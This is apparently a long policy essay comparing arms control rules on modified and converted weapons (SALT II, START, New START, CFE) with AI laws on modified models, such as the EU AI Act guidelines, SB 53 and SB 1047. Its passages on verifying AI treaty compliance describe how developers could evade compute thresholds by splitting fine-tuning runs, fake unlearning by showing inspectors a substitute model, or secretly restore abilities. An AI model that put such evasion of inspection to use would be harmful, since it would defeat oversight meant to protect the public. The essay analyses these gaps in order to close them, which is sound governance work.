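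American officials gave inconsistent public figures for how much the SS-25's throw-weight exceeded the SS-13's. A 1985 press report, *Soviets Don't Honor SALT, but U.S. Will*, said the administration believed the SS-13 had half the throw-weight of the SS-25, which would make the newer missile's 100 percent greater. A year later, the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency put the increase at 50 percent, according to the Washington Post's *Two Sticking Points of SALT* (1986). Marshal Akhromeyev, the Soviet chief of staff, replied that the Americans had underestimated the old missile and overestimated the new one. He gave no figures because the Soviet Union did not disclose its weapons' specifications.

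The United States also argued in the directive that if the SS-25 really was an old type, it broke a different SALT II rule. That rule required the reentry vehicle on certain single-warhead missiles to make up at least half of the throw-weight, so that an owner could not leave room for more warheads and add them later. American intelligence estimated the SS-25's share at 40 to 50 percent. Soviet officials said the true share was above half, and implied that some tests had used a light instrument package in place of the reentry vehicle.

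Some American officials expected the Soviet Union to make a cleverer argument. The half-weight rule applied to missiles with a "bus", a final section that aims and releases warheads, while a looser rule applied to missiles without one. Because the SS-13 had no bus, the Soviet Union could have argued that the SS-25, which did have one, was legally an SS-13 and fell under the looser rule. It never did, but the same question would arise with AI models. If a drafter treats a derivative as the same model as its parent, they have to decide whether it keeps the parent's exemptions after gaining a feature that those exemptions assumed it lacked.

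START's data memorandum later listed a throw-weight of 600 kilograms for the SS-13 and 1,000 for the SS-25, a difference of 67 percent. The two governments treated the memorandum's initial throw-weights for existing missiles as agreed, according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Memorandum of Understanding*. START defined throw-weight slightly differently from SALT II, but that could hardly explain a gap of this size. The Americans appear to have been right about the 5 percent test, but the figures came too late to matter. By June 1986 the Soviet Union had deployed 72 SS-25s, by the American count, and Reagan had cited the missile in announcing that the United States would exceed SALT II's limits.

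The wording of SALT II was precise enough, but the parties still could not apply it because they had no agreed record of the older missile. START addressed this by requiring the parties to exchange technical data and allowing each side to measure the other's missiles at exhibitions. If the parties disagreed about the throw-weight of a new type, or about an increase in the throw-weight of an existing one, the figure in the owner's notification applied until the consultative commission resolved the matter. This rule favours the owner, but it keeps the treaty working during a dispute.

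The parties still disagreed about throw-weight. Edward Rowny, a general who had led the US START negotiators, recalled in the US Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs* that the Soviet side refused to include it in the definition of a new type. Rowny considered it the best measure of what a missile could do. The final text counted an increase in throw-weight only together with a change in length, which inspectors could measure with a tape. That looks like a compromise. New START then dropped the weight tests.

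### What AI laws do with modified models

Legislators have had to decide when someone who modifies an AI model becomes responsible for it as if it were new, although no AI statute uses the word "type" in the arms control sense. Nearly all their answers are based on training computation.

In July 2025, the European Commission issued guidelines on interpreting the EU's AI Act. Under the Act, the "provider" of a general-purpose model must document it, among other duties, and providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks. According to the guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is that the modification took more than one third of the computation used to train the original model. A company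 that exceeds this threshold has duties only for the modification, such as adding its new training data to the existing documentation. The Commission acknowledged that few modifications would currently reach the threshold.

The one-third threshold applies only to others who modify a model, so the original provider cannot use it to avoid its own responsibilities. The guidelines treat everything the provider does to a model after the main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, however much computation it uses.

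The guidelines also cover cases where the original's figures are secret, the problem that made the SS-25 so hard to judge. If a modifier cannot know or estimate the original computation, the Commission substitutes a fixed threshold, which is one third of 10²⁵ operations for a model classed as posing systemic risk and one third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. Because the largest models use far more than 10²⁵ operations, the substitute is usually stricter than the threshold it replaces. START let the owner's figure stand, whereas the Commission counts missing information against the modifier. This is good for safety but slightly odd as a matter of fairness, since the modifier is not the one keeping the figures secret.

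California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification the developer makes to an earlier model. A model can therefore become a frontier model after its release. The statute also requires a developer to publish a report when it deploys a "substantially modified" version of an existing frontier model, but gives no percentage for "substantially".

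SB 53 is weaker when a company modifies a model that someone else trained. A person counts as a frontier developer only if they have used, or intend to use, enough computation to meet the definition of a frontier model. A company that buys or downloads a large model and adds a little training does not meet this condition, even if the total computation used to train the model is above 10²⁶ operations.

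New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. Amendments in 2026 rewrote it largely to follow California's law, including the 10²⁶ threshold, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature first passed, in June 2025, also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computation for the new model cost more than $5 million. That provision would have closed a gap that attribution by ancestry leaves open.

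The most elaborate scheme was in California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill defined a "covered model" as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Its "covered model derivatives" included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and copies fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The original developer would have had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives caused catastrophic harm. A copy fine-tuned with 3 × 10²⁵ operations or more, at a cost above $10 million, would have counted as a new covered model, and whoever fine-tuned it would have been its developer.

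SB 1047's line of 3 × 10²⁵ operations is close to the Commission's for a model trained with just over 10²⁶, where it is about 30 percent of the original compute. For a model trained with ten times as much, it is only 3 percent. The two schemes differ more in who is responsible for modifications below the line. Under SB 1047 the original developer answered for them, even when strangers made them. Developers who publish their weights understandably disliked this. But it meant that someone was responsible for every version of a covered model, whereas under the Commission's guidelines a small modification by an outsider creates no new provider.

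### One model, four modifications

Suppose a developer trains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, which puts the Commission's threshold at 2 × 10²⁵. Four modifications follow, each using 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

| Modification | Its own computation | All modifications so far | Model's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 7.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Second | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 8.4 × 10²⁵ |
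| Third | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 9.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Fourth | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 4.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.08 × 10²⁶ |

A per-change rule compares each modification with the threshold separately. If four different companies make the modifications, none reaches 2 × 10²⁵ or becomes a provider, although together they have used 80 percent as much computation as the original training. A cumulative rule with the same threshold would catch the second modification. California's total passes 10²⁶ only at the fourth modification, and only if one developer has done all the work. If four companies share the work, none of them uses enough computation to be a frontier developer.

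The result also depends on what counts as the original. The fourth company might argue that it started from the third company's version, which had a total of 9.6 × 10²⁵, and that its limit should therefore be 3.2 × 10²⁵. If drafters accept this, each modification raises the limit for the next one. Three companies in turn could each add just under a third, bringing the total to almost 2.4 times the original without any of them exceeding its limit. START's ceiling on throw-weight used the initial value, which prevents this kind of compounding.

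If the first developer doesn't publish how much computation it used and the others cannot estimate it, the Commission's substitute threshold of about 3.3 × 10²⁴ applies, and all four companies are well above it.

A cumulative rule has its own problems, even though it looks safer. Somebody has to keep a running total as the model passes between companies, perhaps in different countries, and each company has an incentive to leave out what the previous one did. Routine maintenance also adds to the total. A developer who updates a model every week with 4 × 10²³ operations will pass 2 × 10²⁵ within a year, even if the updates never change the model in a way that matters. The total never falls, even when a company removes one of the model's abilities.

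Drafters could make the cumulative rule tolerable by restarting the total after each declaration. Once the parties had examined a modified model and recorded it, later changes would count from that version. Similarly, under START, each newly declared type joined the list against which the parties compared later missiles. The restart would have to depend on the examination, though, because otherwise a developer could file a notice before every change and the changes would never add up.

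### How well computation measures a change

All these rules assume that the more computation a modification uses, the more it changes the model. This is reasonable on average for large training runs, but there are serious exceptions.

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model with 32 billion weights on 1,000 questions, each with a worked line of reasoning that a stronger model had written. The training took 26 minutes on 16 specialised chips. The model solved 8 of the 30 problems in a demanding American mathematics competition before the training and 15 afterwards, or 17 when the researchers also made it think for longer before answering. Thirty problems is a small test, but the model also improved on a larger set of mathematics questions and on graduate-level science.

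Even if the chips ran at full speed throughout, the fine-tuning used no more than about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ operations. The original training, on about 18 trillion tokens, would have taken roughly 3.5 × 10²⁴ by the 6ND rule of thumb. The fine-tuning used less than one part in 100,000 of the original computation, and the one-third threshold was more than 40,000 times higher than the amount it used. A regulator relying on that threshold would not have recorded the modification.

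The fine-tuning probably served mostly to bring out an ability the model already had from its original training, and the stronger model probably supplied much of the skill through its worked answers. These points explain why so little fine-tuning was needed, but a treaty partner would worry about what the model could do afterwards. If a little fine-tuning can bring out a hidden ability in mathematics, it might do the same for chemistry, and it would not come near any of these thresholds.

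Some modifications use almost no training computation. A developer can average the weights of two models that share an ancestor, and the result sometimes combines the skills of both. Quantization, which lets more people run a model, also uses very little. By contrast, a company can use a great deal of computation to train a model on text much like its earlier training data and end up with nearly the same model.

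Better methods make the problem worse as a model ages. Suppose the computation needed for a given improvement halves each year. Two years after the release of the model in the example, a change that once took 2 × 10²⁵ operations would take 5 × 10²⁴. The threshold would still be 2 × 10²⁵, so a company could make the same change without taking on any duties.

Absolute thresholds have the same weakness. Kaplan wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it had released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the state of the art. By computation alone, those models would not be frontier models under SB 53. Anthropic would still have the duties that apply to any company that has trained a model above the threshold. A new company whose best model was just as capable might have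 none of those duties if it had never trained a model above the threshold. SB 53 does require a state department to recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027.

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he made the related argument that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous. This is a fair criticism of computation thresholds, but it is a strange reason to prefer having no rule.

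### The case for a crude line anyway

None of the missile percentages marked the point where a change became dangerous. American negotiators on SALT II first sought a strict ban on modifications, including changes to guidance, but dropped it when the Defense Department saw that it would block American plans as well as Soviet ones. They settled on 5 percent, according to the Federation of American Scientists, because photography and remote monitoring would have struggled to detect smaller changes. One official said the rule would allow "endless, elegant modifications". A missile could therefore become far more accurate, and so more useful against enemy silos, without becoming a new type.

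The later treaties relied even more on features that inspectors could check. Throw-weight mattered most but was also the hardest characteristic to establish. START counted a change in throw-weight only when it came with a visible change, and New START used only features that an inspector could count, identify or measure. The negotiators evidently preferred a rule they could apply to one that captured what they cared about, which is understandable after the dispute over the SS-25.

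A threshold based on computation has some of the same advantages. Companies already record how much computation they use, and a modification that uses 2 × 10²⁵ operations needs a large data centre for weeks or months, so two governments could probably agree on whether one had happened. The threshold also exempts thousands of small firms that adapt models for customer service or translation, and these firms would know in advance that they were exempt. A rule based on capability would be closer to the real concern, but every modification would lead to an argument about testing.

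This is a good reason to use a computation threshold to decide who has to file documents, notify a regulator or submit a model for examination, but a much weaker reason to treat every model below the threshold as unchanged. Missile designers could not easily make a missile much more powerful without changing its length, diameter or fuel, so a test of those features caught most of the important changes other than those to guidance. Fine-tuning has no such physical constraint, and some of the most important runs use the least computation.

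The first two rows of the missile definitions suggest a partial remedy. A different number of stages or kind of fuel made a new type regardless of size, because the parties regarded these as changes in kind. A treaty on models could add a few similar triggers alongside its computation threshold. For example, it could require a declaration for training on data about nerve agents, even if the training used only 10¹⁸ operations, and for restoring an ability that the developer had earlier claimed credit for removing. Inspectors would find such runs much harder to detect than a missile with an extra stage, so the triggers would depend on company records and on staff willing to report a breach. The triggers would still close a legal gap, because secretly making such a change would break the treaty even if the computation used was below the threshold.

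The treaty would also have to apply these triggers to models that have been made smaller. In the SALT II talks, after the two sides had agreed on 5 percent, the Soviet delegation suggested limiting only increases in a missile's dimensions and weight. American analysts suspected that the Soviets wanted room for a new medium-sized missile, and the final text restricted most decreases as well. Pruning a covered model to a tenth of its size makes it easier to copy, hide and run, and may preserve the ability that caused it to be covered.

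## Conversion of bombers and launchers under START and New START

The type thresholds mostly dealt with weapons that their owners had improved. An owner could also alter a weapon so that it counted for less, for instance by removing a bomber's nuclear equipment and keeping the aircraft for conventional war. The treaties called this conversion, an agreed physical change after which an item counts in another category or no longer counts. Elimination instead makes an item unusable for its original purpose.

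According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Conversion or Elimination*, the American commentary on that part of START, an eliminated item was no longer subject to the treaty, while a converted item became subject to any limits on its new category. This distinction makes sense because a converted bomber could still fly, so the other side had reason to keep watching it.

### The ladder of bomber categories

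START sorted heavy bombers by the weapons they could carry. A country could convert a bomber to any lower category, in one step or several.

| Category | Warheads counted for each bomber | Change needed to enter the category from above |
|---|---|---|
| Equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles | 10 (American) or 8 (Soviet), up to the agreed number of aircraft | None; this is the top category |
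| Equipped only for other nuclear weapons | 1 | Weapon bays and outside attachments can no longer carry long-range nuclear cruise missiles |
| Equipped for non-nuclear weapons | 0 | Bays and attachments can no longer carry any nuclear weapons |
| Training bomber or former bomber | 0 | Bays and attachments can no longer carry any weapons for surface targets |

The owner had to modify the aircraft's internal weapon bays and remove or modify its external joints, including those for pylons, the struts that hold weapons under a wing. START required that the bays and joints be unable to carry the weapons in question, but the protocol did not prescribe cutting, welding or any other method. Its rules for destruction were much more specific. For example, an owner who eliminated a road-mobile missile launcher had to shorten the vehicle by at least 0.78 metres.

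The first stage of conversion lowered the warhead count the most. Twenty of the first 150 American bombers equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as 200 warheads. Once they could no longer carry those missiles, they counted as 20, although each might still carry 16 or more nuclear bombs and short-range missiles. Removing the rest of their nuclear equipment lowered the count by only the remaining 20. The size of each reduction depended on how many warheads the treaty attributed to each type of bomber and had little to do with how much the change reduced the threat.

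Article IV of the *Treaty on the Reduction and Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* allowed each side a combined total of 75 non-nuclear, training and former bombers. If a country had none of these and wanted to convert 100 nuclear bombers, it could convert only 75, and would have had to eliminate the other 25 or keep counting them as nuclear. Test bombers had a separate limit of 20. Each side could also turn five aircraft into ground trainers by removing at least a third of each wing or the entire vertical stabiliser.

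The ceiling of 75 aircraft also limited what a country could regain by breaking the treaty. If each country had secretly armed all 75 with the largest permitted load of long-range nuclear cruise missiles (20 for an American bomber, 16 for a Soviet one), the United States would have had 1,500 excess missiles and the Soviet Union 1,200. The real figures would probably have been lower, but each side could calculate the worst case, as it could with the cap on removed warheads.

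START also prohibited most conversions that would restore or increase a bomber's capabilities. A country could not give nuclear weapons to a non-nuclear bomber, turn a training bomber into any other kind or make a former bomber into a heavy bomber again. It also could not refit a bomber for long-range nuclear cruise missiles after removing that equipment. The three armed categories of bomber had to use separate air bases, and nuclear weapons for bombers had to be stored at least 100 kilometres from any base for non-nuclear bombers.

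### When the count changed

Each side converted its bombers at facilities it had declared for the purpose. After finishing the work, it notified the other side and moved the bomber straight to a viewing site at the same facility, without flying it. The other side had 20 days to inspect the bomber, counting the day it arrived at the site. The bomber entered its new category when the inspection ended or, if no inspectors came, when the 20 days ran out.

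For a bomber that reached the viewing site on 1 March, the period ended on 20 March. If inspectors finished on 6 March, the bomber changed category that day and the owner could fly it away. The owner could also announce the arrival date in advance, so inspectors could come early and release it sooner.

These rules favoured the owner. The other side could not delay a conversion by declining to inspect it, and its inspectors could not veto it. They signed a factual report, which the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Conversion or Elimination* distinguishes from their government's official judgement. Officials at home made that judgement later, after studying the report. The treaty tied the change of category to the end of the inspection, whatever the inspectors thought of the work. A government that found the conversion inadequate could complain to the consultative commission,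 but normally only after the bomber had moved to its lower category.

Launchers followed a different timetable. An owner who rebuilt a silo or submarine for another type of missile had to make its launchers incapable of firing the old type. A silo counted as the new type once the owner installed the new missile or a training model of it, or put the silo door back, whichever came first. A submarine's launchers changed type together, once the owner had converted all of them and the submarine had begun sea trials. Satellites had a fair chance of detecting a silo door being put back or a submarine leaving harbour, which may be why the treaty set no viewing period for these changes.

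### New START's looser procedure

New START cut the steps of bomber conversion to one, from nuclear to non-nuclear. The treaty's main text, *Measures for the Further Reduction and Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, sets no limit on converted bombers and, unlike START, doesn't list forbidden reconversions. The benefit of converting also changed. Because each bomber counted as one warhead, converting 40 of them freed less than 3 percent of the 1,550-warhead limit but nearly 6 percent of the limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers.

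Part Three of the New START protocol set out the conversion procedures. As the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* explains, an owner could take a bomber out of the limits by "rendering it incapable" of employing nuclear armaments, and a launcher by making it incapable of employing long-range ballistic missiles. The owner also had to let the other side confirm the result.

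The owner could do the work at any declared facility, but had to notify the other side that it had begun and name the procedure. After converting the first item of a type, the owner held an exhibition where the other side's inspectors recorded the features that distinguished the converted item. Inspectors could use these features to check later conversions of that type. For 30 days after the owner gave notice that the work was complete, a converted bomber had to stay on the ground at a viewing site, open to inspection, and a submarine with converted launchers had to be available at a submarine base.

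The New START protocol listed two procedures for converting bombers and two for converting submarine launchers, and it let the owner devise others. The owner had to describe a new procedure in a notification, which could apparently come up to five days after the work started. If the other side had questions, the parties discussed them in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, where the owner demonstrated the procedure. Descriptions, diagrams and photographs could be enough, though the parties could also agree on a visit. The owner could use the procedure in the meantime. According to the American commentary, this flexibility allowed for future planning and new technology.

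Even New START's listed procedure for converting bombers gave owners more choice than START had. START required changes to the "external attachment joints", where a pylon meets the aircraft. New START referred to "external attachments", so an owner could modify another part of the attachment and leave the joint unchanged. The Congressional Research Service describes New START's conversion and elimination rules as "far less demanding" than START's.

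An owner who wanted to destroy a solid-fuelled missile, a mobile launcher or a submarine launcher had to use a listed procedure. For conversions, the owner could choose the method, but the other side had to be able to confirm the result. Russia's objections to American conversions arose from this arrangement.

### The B-1B and the cruise-missile submarines

A conversion is easiest to monitor when no nuclear-armed item of the type remains, as with the B-1B, whose whole fleet the United States converted under New START. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* sets out special rules for the B-1B, which gave the United States one year from the treaty's entry into force to exhibit a converted aircraft and show how it differed from a nuclear one. Aircraft converted before the exhibition counted as non-nuclear if they had the same features as the one exhibited, and those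 converted later went through the ordinary procedure.

Once the United States had converted the last nuclear B-1B, the treaty no longer covered the type or listed it in its database. The two B-1B bases, in South Dakota and Texas, became "formerly declared facilities". Russia kept the right to one inspection a year at one of these bases, where its inspectors could pick up to three aircraft and check that they still could not carry nuclear weapons. The same rules would have applied to any other type that either side fully converted. The inspections still had a purpose because the bombers existed and someone could in principle have altered them again.

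The United States had also converted four Ohio-class submarines from carrying long-range ballistic missiles to carrying conventional cruise missiles. Under START, a submarine's launchers stopped counting only if the country cut out the entire missile section, or all the launch tubes together with the surrounding hull. If the country then refitted the submarine for cruise missiles, the new vertical tubes had to be too narrow for its smallest submarine-launched ballistic missile. The United States kept the original large tubes, so the launchers still counted.

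New START's terms for the four submarines were easier. The United States had to exhibit each submarine within three years of the treaty's entry into force to show that its launchers could not fire ballistic missiles. Russia could then inspect the submarines up to six times over the rest of the treaty's life, but no single submarine more than twice. Each inspection covered at most two launchers, so inspectors could check no more than 12 after the exhibitions, although the four submarines had originally carried 96.

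One exhibition covered the whole B-1B fleet, but each submarine needed its own, probably because a mistake about one submarine would have mattered more. A B-1B counted as one warhead, while each of these submarines had been built for 24 missiles that could each carry several warheads.

The parties also allowed partial conversions. A party could convert some launchers on a ballistic missile submarine and leave the rest in service, but the converted launchers stayed open to inspection for the life of the treaty. The United States could keep nuclear and converted B-52Hs at the same base, and during an inspection there Russia could choose up to two converted bombers to check that they had not been converted back.

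Before New START, the United States had converted five missile silos in California into launchers for missile-defence interceptors. The treaty allowed those five to remain, subject to one exhibition and a second if Russia requested it, but banned further conversions in either direction. A treaty on AI models could similarly accept a few past modifications while prohibiting new ones of the same kind.

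### Why START had no procedure for upgrades

START had a procedure for lowering the number of warheads a bomber counted as, but none for raising it. A country could add long-range nuclear cruise missiles to a bomber that counted as one warhead, provided that aircraft had never been equipped for them before. No inspection followed, and the higher number applied as soon as the bomber left the workshop. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Conversion or Elimination* explains that "there is no cheating scenario that makes sense". If the United States had falsely announced such an upgrade, it would have used up nine more of the 6,000 warheads it was allowed and gained nothing.

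Another part of the same commentary shows an exception to this argument. An owner can benefit from a falsely high warhead count if it later gets credit for giving up those warheads. START therefore let the other side inspect a cruise-missile bomber before its owner destroyed it, to confirm that it belonged to that category. Without this check, a country could have scrapped a bomber that counted as one warhead, claimed credit for removing ten and kept the real cruise-missile bomber.

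The more obvious way to cheat was to upgrade a bomber secretly. A conversion procedure would not have caught that, because a cheating owner would have ignored it. START relied instead on separate bases, distant weapons stores, inspections and its rule of counting bombers by type, which gave owners a reason to keep the categories visibly different. A useful secret force would have required altered aircraft, missiles and trained crews, all hidden for years.

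### Hidden upgrades in AI models

Part of START's reasoning applies to AI models. A developer that says a model has lost an ability is asking for credit and should have to demonstrate the loss. There is less reason to doubt a declaration that a model has gained an ability, because it usually adds to the developer's obligations. An exception would be a treaty that required each country to cut its covered models by, say, a third from a declared starting number. Countries would then have a reason to overstate that number, which they did not have under START's fixed ceilings.

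Substituting one model for another would be easier than substituting one bomber for another. Suppose a developer claims to have removed knowledge of nerve agents from model A, but shows the inspectors model B, which never had that knowledge. Model B passes every test, and the developer goes on using model A. For a bomber conversion, START provided an inspection only after the work was done. Inspectors of an AI model would also need to examine model A before the modification, and then confirm that the model they saw afterwards was derived from it.

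START's approach helps least with hidden upgrades. The *s1* experiment showed that fine-tuning can change a model substantially with very little computation. A developer might secretly use a similarly small run to teach a model not covered by a treaty about nerve agents. The treaty could count the model from the moment the developer saved the altered weights, the closest match to START's rule about leaving the workshop. That would establish when the developer had broken the rules, but it would not help anyone detect the violation.

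The rules that supported START's bomber categories are also hard to reproduce for AI models. Keeping weapons 100 kilometres from a base made a secret upgrade slower and more visible, but distance does little to slow file transfers over a network. A treaty could require developers to serve models it does not cover from computers that cannot alter the weights, and to restrict access to data that teaches dangerous skills. Inspectors could also periodically check that the weights in use matched the ones on record. These measures would help on declared computers, but a developer could still fine-tune the model elsewhere.

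For this reason, a treaty on models would probably need a procedure for upgrades as well as downgrades. Developers might have to log every fine-tuning run, however small, on models above a minimum level of ability, and inspectors might have the right to test uncovered models at short notice. This would be a much heavier burden than START placed on bomber upgrades, and most of the logged runs would be harmless. Drafters would have to set the minimum high enough to exclude ordinary customer-service models.

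START's ban on reversing certain conversions is worth copying. A developer that had taken credit for removing an ability would be barred from restoring it to that model or its descendants, even if it declared the change. It could still declare an upgrade to another model, within the treaty's limits. However, inspectors might not know whether a developer had broken the rule. If a converted bomber has working attachments for nuclear weapons, somebody has either reversed the conversion or never did it properly, and inspectors can examine the hardware to find out which. By contrast, if a model answers a question about nerve agents six months after conversion, the developer may have retrained it, or a tester may have found a better way to ask.

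The inspection window would be harder to set for the same reason. An inspector can probably look over a weapon bay in an afternoon, so 20 or 30 days left plenty of time to arrange the visit. Testers might need all of that time to bring out a hidden ability in a model, and could still miss it. Under a rule like START's, the developer would get credit when the period ended, even if the tests were inconclusive. But if credit required the other side's consent, a hostile government could refuse every conversion and remove the incentive to attempt one. Provisional credit, which the developer would lose if a later test found the ability, looks like a better compromise.

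New START's exhibition of the first converted item would also need adapting for AI models. The exhibition worked because the same physical change had much the same effect on every aircraft of a type. A single exhibition could cover every copy of one set of weights, because the copies are identical. But an unlearning procedure that works on one model may fail on another, even if the same developer applies it in the same way, so each separately modified model would need its own exhibition.

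The treaty would probably have to allow some freedom to devise new procedures, because methods of altering models change too quickly for a fixed list. It could let a developer apply a new unlearning method without waiting for the other side to approve it, but the model would keep its old status until inspectors had at least seen the exhibition and carried out the agreed tests.

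## Conversion and destruction of tanks under the CFE Treaty

New START let owners devise their own conversion procedures, but the CFE Treaty, which 22 states had signed twenty years earlier, was much stricter. A state could convert only nine types of armoured vehicle, and only into 14 listed kinds of civilian machine. It also had to cut up a tank's gun before turning the tank into a civilian machine.

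These rules are in the *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Reduction of Conventional Armaments and Equipment* (1990), which the treaty calls the Protocol on Reduction. "Reduction" covered every accepted way of removing a weapon from the count, including destroying it with explosives and welding it shut for display in a museum. Unless the protocol provided otherwise, the parties had to reduce weapons by methods that would "preclude their further use or restoration for military purposes". The American commentary, the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Reduction*, calls this provision critical because it gave the parties a standard to apply when the detailed instructions were unclear.

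### What a tank could become

The treaty allowed states to convert six types of tank: the Soviet-designed T-54, T-55, T-62, T-64 and T-72, and the German Leopard 1. It also allowed them to convert three infantry carriers, the BMP-1, BTR-60 and OT-64. More modern tanks such as the American M-1 and the Soviet T-80 counted against the treaty's limits but were not on the conversion list, so states could not convert surplus ones into bulldozers.

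The permitted conversions included bulldozers, cranes, fire-fighting vehicles, quarry vehicles, oil rig vehicles, tractors for breaking ice and a vague class of "environmental vehicles". Armies also use bulldozers, and the American commentary acknowledges that several of the listed vehicles could have military uses. The negotiators agreed that the vehicles were for civilian use only, and the protocol barred states from putting them into service with their conventional forces. The parties could change either list through the Joint Consultative Group.

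A state could convert 5.7 percent of its "maximum level for holdings" (the number of tanks it could keep) or 150 tanks, whichever was greater, up to a ceiling of 750. The table shows the results for two states, based on the *Agreement on Maximum Levels for Holdings of Conventional Arms and Equipment* (1990), in which the Warsaw Pact members divided their side's allowance, and the stocks listed in *From Treaty Signature to Ratification*.

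| | Soviet Union | Hungary |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks declared in November 1990 | 20,694 | 1,345 |
| Tanks it could keep | 13,150 | 835 |
| Tanks it had to remove | 7,544 | 510 |
| 5.7 percent of the tanks it could keep | 749 | 47 |
| Most tanks it could convert | 749 | 150 |
| Conversions as a share of removals | 10% | 29% |

Negotiators presumably chose the odd figure of 5.7 percent to let the Soviet Union convert about 750 tanks. The quota for other armoured vehicles was 15 percent, with a ceiling of 3,000, which is exactly 15 percent of the Soviet allowance of 20,000. The Soviet Union was the main supporter of conversion, so it is not surprising that the quotas fit its numbers closely.

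### The cuts

A state had to bring each tank to a declared reduction site with its hull, turret and main gun assembled. This stopped states from collecting parts of derelict tanks and claiming credit for a whole one. The treaty gave credit only for weapons that a state had declared at signature, so a state would have gained nothing by building new tanks to scrap them.

The table compares the work required before a tank is converted with the work required to destroy one by cutting. The breech is the rear end of the gun, where the crew loads it, and the trunnions are the pivots on which the gun tilts.

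| Part | Before conversion | Destruction by cutting |
|---|---|---|
| Turret and weapon-operating equipment | Removed | Removed |
| Breech | Welded in at least two places, or its ring cut through on one side | Same |
| Gun tube | Cut in two within 100 mm of the breech ring | Same |
| Trunnions | One cut, with its mount | Same |
| Turret opening in the hull | Front half removed with the top armour | Two sections cut from the rim, each spanning at least 60 degrees |
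| Hull | Top armour removed from the front to the middle of the turret opening, with the upper part of the sides and front | Both sides cut away around the final drives, which turn the tracks |

According to the American commentary, destruction was meant to remove a tank's firepower, mobility and armour. Conversion removed the firepower and much of the armour, but left the final drives intact because a bulldozer needs them.

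The protocol offered three other ways to destroy a tank. A state could set off explosives at specified points, crush the hull and turret until each was at least 20 percent narrower, or drop a heavy steel ball on the tank until the hull had cracked in three places and the turret in one. The state could choose a different method for each tank.

For artillery, the negotiators required damage to both the tube and the breech. Some guns have replaceable tubes, so an owner who destroyed only the tube could have restored the gun with a spare.

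### Credit first, bulldozer later

A tank was no longer counted once its owner had made the required cuts to it and notified the other parties, even if nobody had started building a bulldozer from it. The Soviet Union had argued for this rule to make its deadlines easier to meet. Under Article VIII of the CFE Treaty, each state had to complete 25 percent of its reductions within 16 months of entry into force, 60 percent within 28 and all of them within 40.

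The owner still had to report the cut-up hull in the regular exchanges of information until it had finished the civilian vehicle. If it gave up on the conversion, it had to destroy the hull. Suppose a state cuts up 100 T-55s in month 12 to make bulldozers. Its tank count falls by 100 at once, but it must keep reporting the 100 hulls. By month 30 it has finished 80 bulldozers and run out of customers. It stops reporting those 80 once it has notified the other states that they are finished, and it has until month 40 to destroy the remaining 20 hulls. For armoured vehicles other than tanks, the final deadline was month 64.

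Other parties could send inspectors to watch the cuts, and the owner could not refuse them. The inspectors had no right to watch the civilian work that followed, but they could inspect the finished vehicles. No state had to accept more than ten of these later inspections a year. This division of effort seems reasonable, since the cuts achieved most of what the treaty was meant to achieve.

### The other ways out

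States could also remove weapons from the count in several minor ways, each with a quota set as a percentage of the weapons of that kind that the state could keep.

| Route | Quota | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Static display | 1 percent or eight items, whichever was greater | Engine removed or encased in concrete or resin; gun welded or filled |
| Ground targets | 2.5 percent of tanks and of other armoured vehicles; 50 self-propelled guns | Cuts to the gun and the drive |
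| Ground instruction | 5 percent of combat aircraft and of attack helicopters | Helicopter's tail cut off; for aircraft, fuselage cut in two or other disabling work |
| Aerial targets | 200 combat aircraft | Destruction in flight; documentary evidence within 90 days |
| Accident | 1.5 percent | Notice within seven days; documentary evidence within 90 days |

The quotas for Soviet tanks converted, put on display, used as ground targets or lost in accidents add up to about 1,400. The Soviet Union would therefore have had to destroy at least 6,100 of its 7,544 surplus tanks outright, apart from two working examples of each type that it could keep for museums.

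Quotas were especially useful where inspectors could see little. According to the American commentary, negotiators capped the number of aircraft used as aerial targets because they could not agree on a right to inspect the process. States did not have to provide photographs as evidence of an accident, since many aircraft are lost at sea. A state that lied about its accidents could therefore have hidden some weapons, but only up to 1.5 percent.

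### Trainers and look-alikes

A two-seat training version of a fighter can often carry weapons, so it counted as a combat aircraft. The *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Reclassification of Specific Models or Versions* (1990) allowed each state to remove up to 550 such trainers from the count, including at most 130 MiG-25Us. Only seven Soviet-designed models qualified, and the parties could never add to the list.

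The owner had to remove the weapon attachments, firing controls, aiming equipment and systems for reconnaissance and electronic warfare. It also had to remove the wiring or cut out sections of it. At least 42 days before disarming the first aircraft of a model, it sent the other parties a diagram of the weapon systems and photographs of each component to be removed. An aircraft that had never had any of this equipment needed only certification.

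A reclassified trainer was removed from the count, even without an inspection, unless another state raised an "ambiguity" within 30 days of being told that the work was complete. If one did, the aircraft remained in the count until the parties settled the matter. A single state could therefore block a reclassification indefinitely, according to the *Article XXII* section of the American commentary. NATO members had little to lose from this rule because none of their models were on the list. They trained pilots on two-seat versions of modern aircraft such as the F-16, which they considered too valuable to disarm.

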